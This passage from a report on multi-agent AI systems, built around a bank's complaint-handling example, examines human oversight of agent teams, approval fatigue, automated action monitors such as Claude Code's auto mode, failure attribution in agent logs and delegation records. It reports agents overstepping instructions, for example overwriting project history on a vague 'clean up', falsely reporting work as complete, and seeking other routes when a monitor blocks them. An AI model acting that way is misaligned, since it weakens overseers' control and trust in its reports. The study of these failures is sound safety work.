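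Srinivasan and colleagues tried to restore responsibility in several ways. In one, the manager wrote safety requirements for the whole system and gave them to every coder. In another, the manager made one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and free to change any file. The table shows the average gain in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points, with the single agent for comparison.

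| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The combination worked most reliably, though it closed only about two thirds of the gap on the news task. The document did not lead coders to test the program more often, so it apparently made them more cautious within their own modules.

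Review did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system and could withhold approval. This may be because they approved each module separately. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help either. Those coders also had permission to fix problems in one another's modules, so the safety lead's advantage seems to come from being the only agent with that job. Firms make one person responsible for an outcome for the same reason, but the safety lead is an AI agent and cannot be held accountable for the result.

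The remedy also worked in consulting, at least for Opus 4.1. An ethics lead who had authority over the team and sat outside the usual chain of delegation raised the proposals' ethics scores above the single agent's. Most of the other models had smaller gaps to close. In one comparison, 124 of 150 single-agent runs with Sonnet 4.6 produced no usable score, mainly because the agent wrote no proposal, so the results for that model provide little evidence.

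A lead agent that can change any file has the broad power that supporters of strict permissions want to avoid. The bank could compromise by letting a lead read the whole complaint and the client's statement, and letting it stop a payment but not make or alter one. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test a lead with only the power to stop.

### Information barriers in human firms

Human firms also limit what employees can see. A bank, for example, puts an information barrier between its advisers and its traders so that the traders don't learn particular facts, such as a planned takeover. But the traders still know the law on insider dealing, and compliance staff can usually see both sides.

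An orchestrator that splits a task may unintentionally hide the rules along with the facts, and there may be no equivalent of the compliance staff. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an orchestrator as having authority but seeing little of its subagents' reasoning, and a subagent as controlling the work but lacking wider context. It contrasts this with human organisations, where the chain of command settles who is ultimately responsible. The contrast probably makes human organisations look better than they are. Srinivasan and colleagues cite the *Challenger* disaster as a case of well-intentioned people failing as a group, and neither of their studies gave the same divided tasks to human teams.

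To copy the more useful part of the human arrangement, the bank can still keep client data divided among its agents but tell every agent that the bank refunds all wrongful charges, much as the safety document did. A structured handover could carry that rule from one agent to the next. An agent or employee who can see the client's full statement would then check the final refund against that statement.

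### What would settle the matter

The two studies don't show whether the harm comes from splitting the task or from working alongside other agents. A better experiment would use tasks whose goals are compatible, so that breaking a limit is plainly a failure rather than a choice between demands that can't both be met. The bank could run each arrangement on 500 old complaints, half of them from clients with further wrongful charges on their statements, and count how often each one refunded the full amount.

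One arrangement would give a single agent the whole complaint. Another would give a single agent the team's sub-tasks one at a time, clearing its memory after each. If this second agent missed as many charges as the team did, the cause would be the narrow view, and giving every agent the full rule should help. If only the team missed them, the cause would be how agents behave when others share the job. All versions would need the same computing budget.

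To find out whether testing the finished work is what protects clients, the bank could have software compare the proposed refund with the full statement in a random half of the runs and show every agent the result. If the agents then corrected the refund, the bank could rely on that check and might not need a lead agent. If they saw the missing £220 and still closed the complaint, the bank would need someone with the authority to stop them.

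The choice of models matters as much as the design. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and the OpenAI models in the first study were weak or poorly suited to the task. Developers have since released more capable models. The experiment should therefore include current models from several developers, as well as teams that combine models from different developers. Comparing these agents with human teams given the same divided instructions would show whether agents lose track of the overall task more often than people do.

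## Can one person still oversee a team of agents?

When agents lose track of the whole job, the bank's manager might still notice. All four positions rely on a person above the agents to set their goals, approve payments, settle unclear cases or answer for the result. A manager may be able to do this for one case handler and one payment reviewer, but not for twenty agents.

### How many agents fit under one manager

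Span of control is the number of subordinates one supervisor can oversee well. Firms once had about four employees to a manager and later moved closer to ten, partly because computers took over much of the reporting. A supervisor can handle more people if they all do similar, routine tasks and their mistakes show up quickly.

Agents change the calculation mainly because they work so fast. Suppose the bank puts 20 agents under one manager, and each takes 30 consequential actions an hour, such as requesting a payment or changing a client's record. If the manager needs 45 seconds to review an action, the time to review one hour of the agents' work is

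$$20 \times 30 \times 45 \text{ seconds} = 27{,}000 \text{ seconds} = 7.5 \text{ hours}$$

A manager who did nothing else could review 80 actions an hour, which is less than three agents produce.

If the agents escalate only 5% of their actions, the manager sees 30 an hour and needs 22.5 minutes to review them. But the other 570 go ahead unseen, so the clients' safety now depends on the rule that selects the 30. Suppose 6 of the 600 actions are harmful. A rule that picked actions at random would show the manager one of these about every three hours, while a very good rule would show the manager all six. The manager also has to recognise them:

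$$\text{share stopped} = \text{share escalated} \times \text{share of those that the manager rejects}$$

If the rule escalates 90% of harmful actions and the manager rejects 80% of those, the bank stops 72% overall. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes this kind of oversight as allocating attention instead of issuing commands.

### Why people are bad at watching machines

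The calculation assumes that the manager reviews the last request of the day as carefully as the first. Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is unlikely in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave people with the rest, including watching for rare faults. Bainbridge cited research showing that even motivated people can keep their attention on a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. People also lose skills they don't use, and handling a fault takes more skill than normal operation. Nor can people check a computer's decisions in real time if it makes them faster and from more information than a person could.

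Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) applied similar arguments to government. Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot do the oversight such policies expect of them. Requiring a person to watch a faulty system can make matters worse, because the system then seems safe enough to use. Green wanted agencies to produce evidence that oversight works before adopting a system.

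Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine proposes and to overlook problems it doesn't flag. The bank's manager might approve a payment because the payment reviewer already has. People develop alarm fatigue when they hear so many alarms, most of them false, that they stop responding properly. Approval fatigue is the equivalent for people who must repeatedly give an agent permission.

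Loss of skill takes longer to appear, and the recent studies of agents don't follow people for long enough to measure it, but they do suggest what a firm would lose. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When a session ran into trouble, experts in the subject still reached a verifiable success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices also gave up more often. Claude judged each user's expertise from the transcript, so the categories are rough, but a manager who no longer knows how to settle a complaint would probably struggle to step in when an agent mishandles one.

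### How people supervise agents in practice

Most of the field data comes from programming, and much of it from Anthropic, which sells the agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary.

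However, people mostly interrupt to improve the agent's work rather than to prevent harm. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason, at 32%, was to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found the same emphasis. While 65% said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, only 34% mentioned stopping a risky or destructive command.

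People also supervise less closely when the work is harder. Among customers who build their own agents on Claude, Anthropic found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. People mainly keep control of the goals. In the 400,000 sessions, they made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. An instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100.

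Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Wu and colleagues report that 61% of developers who closely reviewed most or all of the generated code often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that chance could explain. These approvals matter because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

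Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help. Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much the developers used agents. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also didn't add safeguards to compensate. The survey relies on volunteers' self-reports and cannot show what caused these patterns. Still, the bank has little reason to expect that a warning about fraud would make its manager read more carefully.

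### Tests with planted dangers

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A careful person would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To find out whether they are, someone has to plant a request that a careful person would refuse.

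In a test by Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers used an agent for coding work. At one point in each session, Anthropic changed the wording of a permission request to describe a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the request only 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, an automated check in which a model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue therefore explains part of the failure, but even fresh testers missed about five out of six. They may not have understood the commands, or even read them.

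Adding the testers' review to auto mode would have stopped only 6 more commands, raising the total from 937 to 943 of the 1,053. Anthropic published the test to justify making auto mode the default, and the testers were not protecting their own projects. A developer whose own database was at risk might do better. The result is still strong evidence against relying on a person who clicks through requests all day.

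People did better when the requests were in plain language and problems were common. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had requested. One group was asked to approve each action, and another saw only those that a model escalated. A third set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

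| Arrangement | Requests per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| A model escalates some actions | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

The model escalated all seven unrequested actions, but people approved almost half of them. Even a perfect rule for choosing what to escalate is therefore not enough if the reviewer approves actions too easily.

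Users who set their own rules chose "ask" for 81% of them, but when the assistant asked, they still approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Setting the rules also took time, so this group did not reliably save time compared with the people who approved everything.

Yan assigned the last recruits only to the group with its own rules, which weakens the comparison. Some participants may also have welcomed an action that the study counted as overreach. In the group asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But the group with its own rules had the highest approval rate for all seven actions, so the airport call alone doesn't explain the result.

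### What each remedy saves and how it fails

The table shows how much of the bank manager's time different remedies would take per hour of the agents' work. The 0.8% is the share of tool calls that appeared irreversible in Anthropic's sample of almost a million. The pause and the faster review are invented for illustration.

| Arrangement | Reviews | Manager's time |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 600 | 7.5 hours |
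| Approve only irreversible acts, at 0.8% of actions | About 5 | Under 4 minutes |
| Review a random 5% | 30 | 22.5 minutes |
| Review the 5% that agents are least sure about | 30 | 22.5 minutes |
| Review an escalated 5% with a 30-second pause before each approval | 30 | 37.5 minutes |
| Review an escalated 5% with an AI assistant that halves the time | 30 | About 11 minutes |

Requiring approval only for irreversible actions saves the most time, but the bank would probably save less than the table suggests, because its agents make payments that it may not get back. Nearly half of the tool calls in the sample, by contrast, were for software engineering, where developers can often restore an earlier version.

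Someone also has to identify the irreversible acts correctly. Yan built software that used a model to sort tools by their effects, such as spending money or deleting something. When a user prohibited one kind of action, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools that could perform it. Reversible acts can cause permanent harm, too. If an agent changes the account number in a client's file, the bank can easily undo the change, but not a payment already sent to the new account.

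Random sampling is better at finding recurring faults than single mistakes. In an eight-hour day the agents take 4,800 actions, and a 5% sample contains 240. If a faulty prompt spoils 1% of all actions, the chance that at least one appears in the sample is

$$1 - 0.99^{240} \approx 91\%$$

The manager could then correct the prompt. But a single wrong payment has only a 5% chance of being in the sample, and the bank may already have sent the money. Sampling works best where the bank can reverse individual mistakes. It also lets the manager see some actions that an escalation rule missed.

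In escalation by uncertainty, agents ask for help when they are unsure. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests that it recognizes some of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic warns that it may not stop at the right moments. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies failures that users experience, includes both asking too little and asking too much.

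An agent that is confidently wrong won't ask. At the bank, the case handler that confused two clients with the same surname was confident that it was paying the right one. Yan's software sent a tool to the user when the model had little confidence in its label, which happened for only 3 of 120 tools. This reduced the share of prohibited tools that could run without review from 14% to 11%, but raised the share of unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%.

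Other escalation rules depend on what an agent tries to do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. The agent may read files and edit those in its own project without review. Most other actions go to a fast filter that errs toward flagging them, and a model then reasons about the flagged ones. If the model blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job. The system alerts a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

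The system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 mostly harmless actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses the company examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes, and the model treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. An agent team at the bank might similarly treat "clear the March complaints" as approval for an unusually large payment.

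Delegation makes it harder to judge whether the user consented to an action, because an orchestrator's instruction looks to a subagent like a request from the user. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the orchestrator hands over the task, while it can still compare the instruction with what the user wanted. It then checks the subagent's actions before the results go back to the orchestrator.

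Added friction deliberately slows approval. For example, the bank could require the manager to type the last four digits of the account number from the client's complaint before approving a payment. Wu and colleagues found some indirect evidence for this approach: developers who compared the old and new versions of the code line by line were less likely to approve destructive commands and access to sensitive files without close review. But careful people may be inclined both to compare code line by line and to review such requests closely.

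Too much friction can backfire, as with Codex's approval requests. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because so many requests were pushing its engineers to switch off the checks. So the bank should save friction for the few payments that deserve it, and not let the manager turn it off.

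An AI assistant for the manager could compare each payment with the complaint and show only the discrepancies. Auto mode's results suggest that such an assistant could catch much more than a tired person would. However, it may make the same mistakes as the agents it checks, and the manager may stop looking for anything it hasn't flagged. Auto mode hides the agent's explanations from the model that reviews its actions, which partly prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

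The manager may also do better to review plans than single actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Many of those rejections probably reflect preferences rather than dangers, but they show that people read plans. For the complaint about a £20 monthly fee, a manager who saw the plan could ask why the agents intended to refund only March, a question the payment request alone would not prompt.

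### Judging a day's work at once

Each piece of work a manager has to judge is also getting larger. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. In February 2026, Anthropic cited METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. METR originally found the horizon doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added tasks that would take people far longer, and some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

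A time horizon measures how long a skilled person would need for a task, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares that person to a new employee or freelancer who doesn't know the project. The agent may finish much sooner, so a manager could assign a day's work in the morning and have to judge it that afternoon. By definition, a model fails about half its attempts at tasks as long as its horizon.

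Suppose each of the bank's 20 agents delivers one piece of work a day that would take a person eight hours, and the manager can review it in a tenth of that time. The manager would need 48 minutes for each agent, or 16 hours a day. A manager who can't approve every action may therefore be unable to review all the finished work either.

The horizon is uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time barely changed under different assumptions, but that errors in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a five-hour horizon could be anywhere from about 2 to 12 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that real work is much harder for agents than METR's tasks. At an 80% success rate, estimates based on METR's data were 33 times as long as the tasks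 that agents completed in OpenAI's own research. A bank should test agents on its own complaints before assuming they can work alone for a day.

Agents are also weaker at the tasks people find hardest to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Software can confirm that 500 refunds add up, but the manager may have to read a long case file to decide whether the bank treated a distressed client fairly.

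Some developers already review work in large batches. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three sets of code changes to review in the morning. Of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with agents, and 41% often saw agents report work as complete when parts were missing or broken. Most said agents reduced their workload, but 58% found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents.

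The bank could divide the work at points where a mistake is still easy to fix. The manager might approve the plan and look at the first ten refunds, to catch any misunderstanding before the agents repeat it in the other 490. The agents would then process those in batches, with a limit on the total, and software would compare each batch with the clients' statements.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight of AI into layers. Some people correct individual outputs in real time, while others look for patterns over days or weeks and change the system, or enforce legal and contractual duties. One manager at a bank can't correct the outputs of 20 busy agents in real time, but might notice that refunds to one group of clients have fallen and ask someone to correct the prompt. The bank would still need software or more people to stop a bad payment before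 it left.

### Measuring whether oversight works

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A manager's name on every approval would not meet that standard. The manager's own sense of control wouldn't either, since participants in Yan's study reported a high degree of control under all three arrangements, even the one that blocked the fewest unrequested actions.

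The bank could plant bad payment requests among the real ones, with software to block them from being paid. Planting two a day for 50 working days would give it 100 tests. A manager who refused 80 would have a catch rate of 80%, give or take about 8 percentage points. The bank should compare the catch rate early and late in the day, and count the good payments the manager refused. It should plant few enough that the manager doesn't become more alert than usual.

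These tests don't measure how many harmful actions never reach the manager. An auditor with enough time and access to the original complaints could estimate that by checking a random sample of the actions that the rule let through. If the auditor found 3 wrong payments in 1,000, the bank could weigh the likely losses against the cost of escalating more cases.

The manager must also be able to act in time. The bank could run drills in which an agent starts sending test payments to the wrong accounts, and record how long the manager takes to notice, how long the agents take to stop and how many payments go through in the meantime. In other drills, the manager would settle complaints without agents, so that the bank could detect a loss of skill before an emergency. The bank should also check whether managers who stop a payment are later penalized for missing their targets.

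The bank could test what the manager adds by randomly splitting low-value escalated payments between the automated check alone and that check followed by the manager's review. Auditors would then compare wrong payments and wrongful refusals in the two groups. If the manager made no difference, the bank would have someone to blame but no extra protection, which is how a moral crumple zone arises.

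The bank could use the same tests to decide how many agents the manager should oversee. It could start with three, add more while the manager's catch rate held steady, and reduce the number if the rate fell. It would need to repeat the tests when a new model changed how often the agents made mistakes, because a manager who rarely sees a bad payment may become less likely to recognise one.

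## Can harm be traced through a chain of agents?

When a bad payment gets past the manager as well, the bank has to find out what went wrong. In the mix-up over two clients with the same surname, suppose both are called Evans, the payment was £400, and a third agent sent the money after the payment reviewer approved it. There are three questions to ask about this payment, and each has a different answer.

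| Question | Answer | Evidence the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent paid the wrong account? | The agent that sends payments | A log of tool calls |
| Which step caused the failure? | The case handler opened the wrong file | A judgement about what would otherwise have happened |
| Who should answer for it? | The employee who launched the team without a second identifier, knowing that clients share surnames | Records of what each person decided, knew and could change |

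A log usually settles the first question, unless several agents share one login. The other two are harder.

### Defining the step that caused a failure

Most research on this problem uses a definition from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* They take a failed run and imagine replacing one agent's mistake with the correct action, with the later steps adjusted to match. If the task would then have succeeded, the mistake is "decisive". When a run contains several decisive mistakes, they choose the earliest:

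$$t^* = \min\{\,t : Z(\tau) = 1 \text{ and } Z(\tau^{(t)}) = 0\,\}$$

Here $\tau$ is the run, $\tau^{(t)}$ is the same run with step $t$ corrected, and $Z$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The responsible agent is the one that acted at step $t^*$.

Two mistakes in the Evans case are decisive. The payment would have gone to the right client if the case handler had opened the right file, or if the payment reviewer had compared the account with the complaint and sent the request back. Under the definition, the case handler is the "responsible agent" because its mistake came first. This suits an engineer looking for the source of a fault, but it is a poor way to assign responsibility. Even a reviewer that approved every request would not be the "responsible agent" if another agent had made a decisive mistake earlier.

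### How well software finds the fault

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed runs from 127 agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. Software had generated most of the teams, but 58 of the logs came from Magentic-One, a team of five agents that people had designed. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the decisive mistakes. Even with the full logs, each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, and they settled these by discussion.

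Language models did much worse. Showing GPT-4o the whole log at once was the best method for finding the responsible agent, and it was right 53.5% of the time. Going through the log one step at a time was the best method for finding the exact step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. On the longest logs, every method's accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero.

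Newer methods reconstruct how information moved between agents. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) links each step to the earlier steps whose results it used, marks suspicious steps and follows their effects to the final answer. In one example, a team of agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another overlooked *Demon Slayer* when it compared the rankings at step 16, and the team gave the wrong total at step 19. Following the links backwards leads to step 16, where the information was available but the agent misused it.

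*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) starts from the final result and uses records of handovers to choose which earlier steps a model should read. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5 and other models to find the fault without such help, and found that recent models have improved.

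| Study | Logs | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best methods of 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, generated teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, Magentic-One | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, generated teams | 66.7% | 50.8% |
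| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, Magentic-One | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Luo and colleagues, with GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The best accuracy at identifying the exact step that caused a failure has more than tripled since 2025, but it is still close to 50%. The test conditions also differed, as Luo and colleagues gave the model the correct answer to each Who&When task and Liao and colleagues did not. The bank would often have the correct answer because the right client would complain.

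Failures remain hard to trace in long logs. LongRCA contains 1,140 failures with an average of 156 steps. Even when Luo and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the correct step, their method succeeded only about a third of the time.

Some much higher scores come from tests on errors that researchers inserted on purpose so that they would know where each failure began. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) located 90.9% of inserted errors but only 27.1% of those in a set of naturally occurring failures. Inserting an error can leave clues to its location. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), in one part of the dataset of inserted errors, the agent stopped writing out its reasoning after the faulty step. Picking the last step with any reasoning therefore found the error 99.7% of the time, without any understanding of what had gone wrong.

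Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the internal activity of small models as the models processed a log. For one Qwen model and the shorter logs, the classifier found the faulty step 47.6% of the time, while the model itself named it 14.3% of the time with the best prompt. The model apparently had useful information that its answers didn't reflect, which is a reason to expect further progress.

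The current methods can already help the bank improve its team. Zhang and colleagues' three methods were often wrong about single failures, but on the Magentic-One logs, all three matched the experts on which agent made decisive mistakes most often. When Deng and colleagues used their diagnoses to revise agents' written instructions, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the same revision process without the diagnoses. A bank with several hundred failed complaints could use such a tool to decide which agent to fix first, but it shouldn't use one to decide which vendor pays for a single wrong payment.

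### Handovers designed for tracing

A firm can make agents hand over work in a form that shows where an error entered, instead of searching a log after a failure. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested a chain of three agents in which a planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the problem with that answer in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak assigned three models to these roles in eight configurations and gave them 673 multiple-choice questions from three benchmarks, covering programming, logic and school or university exams.

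In the simple version, each agent passed its answer to the next. In the "accountable" version, the agents used a fixed format, and software checked and saved the answer at each stage. The accountable version's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.3 percentage points to a gain of 36.2. Accuracy changed little in most of the 24 comparisons, and the median gain was 1.6 points. Five of the seven largest gains came from the programming questions.

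The handovers may not have caused those large gains. In the accountable version, a Claude planner got 96% of the programming questions right before it had received anything from another agent, compared with 54% when the same model answered alone. Most of that improvement must therefore have come from something else, such as different instructions or a stricter answer format.

The saved answers make errors easy to locate because software compares the answer at each stage with the correct one. An executor that replaces the planner's correct answer with a wrong one has "harmed" it, and one that corrects a wrong answer has "repaired" it. The same test applies to the critic. As executor, Claude, for example, repaired 10.0% of answers and harmed 0.25%.

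However, Barrak's rule blames the critic only for making a correct answer wrong, not for failing to correct a wrong one. At the bank, the payment reviewer would again escape blame for approving the payment to the wrong Evans. Applying the rule also requires knowing the correct answer, which Barrak acknowledges a firm may not have while the agents are working. Without it, the firm would have to rely on unit tests or other checks.

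The accountable version cost two to three times as much as a single model, and the typical wait rose from about 2 seconds in the lightest setups to 20–25 seconds in the heaviest. On each benchmark, the best chain was at most about one percentage point more accurate than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, so the main reason to use such a chain is the record it leaves.

The bank could copy the useful part with little effort. The case handler would record the client number, the account number, and the document it had compared each with, instead of marking a client as "verified". The bank could then trace the wrong Evans to the first handover where the account number differed from the one in the complaint.

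### Signed reports in a long chain

An agent at the top of a long chain can't easily inspect the work at the bottom. Suppose the bank's case handler asks a tracing firm's agent to find a payment that went missing abroad, and the tracing agent asks a data firm's agent for the recipient's account details. The bank may not know the data firm exists.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes passing signed reports up the chain. The tracing agent checks the data agent's work, signs a statement about the result and sends it to the case handler. The case handler checks the tracing agent's own work and whether it properly checked the data agent's. Each agent answers for the agent directly below it, so the bank doesn't have to monitor every agent in the chain.

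The digital signature proves who vouched for the report and that nobody altered it afterwards. It doesn't prove that the signer checked anything carefully. Reports can also become less reliable as the chain grows. If each of five agents signs a correct report 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five reports are correct is

$$0.95^5 \approx 77\%$$

The case handler should therefore ask for the signature and some of the evidence, such as the document the data agent copied the account number from. If a payment goes to the wrong account, the signed reports at least show which agent first vouched for that account.

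### Can an agent accept liability?

Tomašev and colleagues also propose "liability firebreaks", named after the strips of cleared land that stop a forest fire from spreading. At a firebreak, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter firebreaks for irreversible acts, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database.

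The first option moves liability from one of the bank's agents to another, which changes nothing because agents have no assets and the same bank is liable for both. Although this option sounds like insurance, only the option to stop and ask a person offers any protection within a single firm.

Accepting liability can matter between firms. If the tracing firm has agreed by contract to be bound by what its agent accepts, the bank can recover its loss from that firm even when the data firm made the mistake. The tracing firm, rather than the bank, chose the data firm and can then try to recover the money from it. A building contractor takes on the same kind of risk for its subcontractors.

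A deposit could back the agent's promise instead, but it would have to cover the damage the agent can do before anyone notices. Suppose the tracing agent can release payments of up to £500 and makes 100 of them before the first complaint arrives. If all of them are wrong, the loss could reach £50,000, and a £1,000 deposit would cover only 2% of that. The bank would need a larger deposit, an insurer or a lower cap on the total the agent can release.

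Agents also shouldn't decide for themselves whether to accept liability and continue. An agent trained to finish tasks has a reason to accept it, because stopping delays the task and the agent wouldn't have to pay. The firm that would pay should set a limit on liability in advance, and software should stop the agent when it reaches that limit. A limit set too low would bring back approval fatigue.

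### Identity and delegation records

A promise to pay can't be enforced if nobody can prove which firm's agent made it. This is harder to prove for agents than for employees, because an operator can run thousands of identical copies of an agent, change the model behind one copy, or shut a copy down after a few minutes.

A useful record also has to distinguish parties that are easy to confuse. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, separates the owner, who keeps an agent running and can shut it down, from the principal, on whose behalf it acts. The delegator, who assigns a particular task, may be a third party. If the bank rents its case handler from a vendor, the vendor may be the owner and the bank the principal, while an orchestrator is the delegator. A log that lists only the orchestrator would leave out both firms.

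In Ferreira's theory, the principal is responsible for an agent's conduct while the principal's authorization lasts. If an agent has no principal, its owner is responsible. Investigators can therefore look for a person or firm at the end of every chain, but the theory doesn't settle how a vendor and a bank should divide a loss that both helped to cause.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity with four parts. The table applies the four parts to the bank's case handler.

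| Part of the identity | What it establishes | What the bank could check |
|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint of the model | Which model the owner registered | Whether the vendor registered the model it sold |
| Fingerprint of behaviour | How the agent normally performs | Whether the agent has started to act like a different model |
| Cryptographic key | Which registered agent signed a message | Whether the payment request came from this case handler |
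| Delegation | Which person authorised the agent, for what and until when | Whether the authority covered this payment and was still valid |

The delegation part is meant to stop an owner from denying responsibility for what an agent did. If the bank's manager signs a credential that lets the case handler request payments until Friday, the manager can't plausibly claim on Monday that nobody authorised Thursday's payment. Systems that narrow an agent's permissions at each handover can use the same credentials, so the bank could use one mechanism to enforce its limits and keep its records.

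The behavioural fingerprint is meant to catch an owner who registers a safe model and then quietly runs another. It can reveal a swap only if the new model behaves measurably differently. Ramil and colleagues prove that their framework resists impersonation and enforces time limits if standard cryptography is secure. A thief who stole the case handler's key could still sign requests in the handler's name until someone cancelled the key. A valid signature from the manager also doesn't show that the manager understood what the agent would do with the authority.

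### Chains that cross company boundaries

When a chain includes agents outside the bank, the bank can no longer inspect and change every agent in it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of governance. One organisation may control all the agents, several may share an environment with agreed rules, or the agents may interact on public infrastructure with no central authority. At each successive level, the deploying firm can apply fewer of the controls itself. The table applies these levels to an investigation by the bank.

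| Governance | Example | What the bank can do after a wrong payment |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation | The bank's own agent team | Read every log, re-run the work and change any agent |
| Several organisations with shared rules | The tracing firm's agent on a payments platform | Read its own logs and whatever the rules require the others to share |
| No central authority | An unknown agent on the open internet | Read its own logs and look for public evidence of who runs the agent |

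In the case of the missing payment, suppose the data firm's agent returned the wrong account details. The bank's log contains its request to the tracing agent and the reply. The tracing firm's log contains its agent's request to the data firm's agent and the reply. Only the data firm can see why its agent chose that account, and it has a financial reason not to investigate thoroughly. It may also have a duty to keep its other clients' records private.

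The signed reports would show that the wrong account number came from the data firm, but not whether its agent misread a document or the tracing agent made an unclear request about the wrong person. Each firm could truthfully say that its agent followed the request it received.

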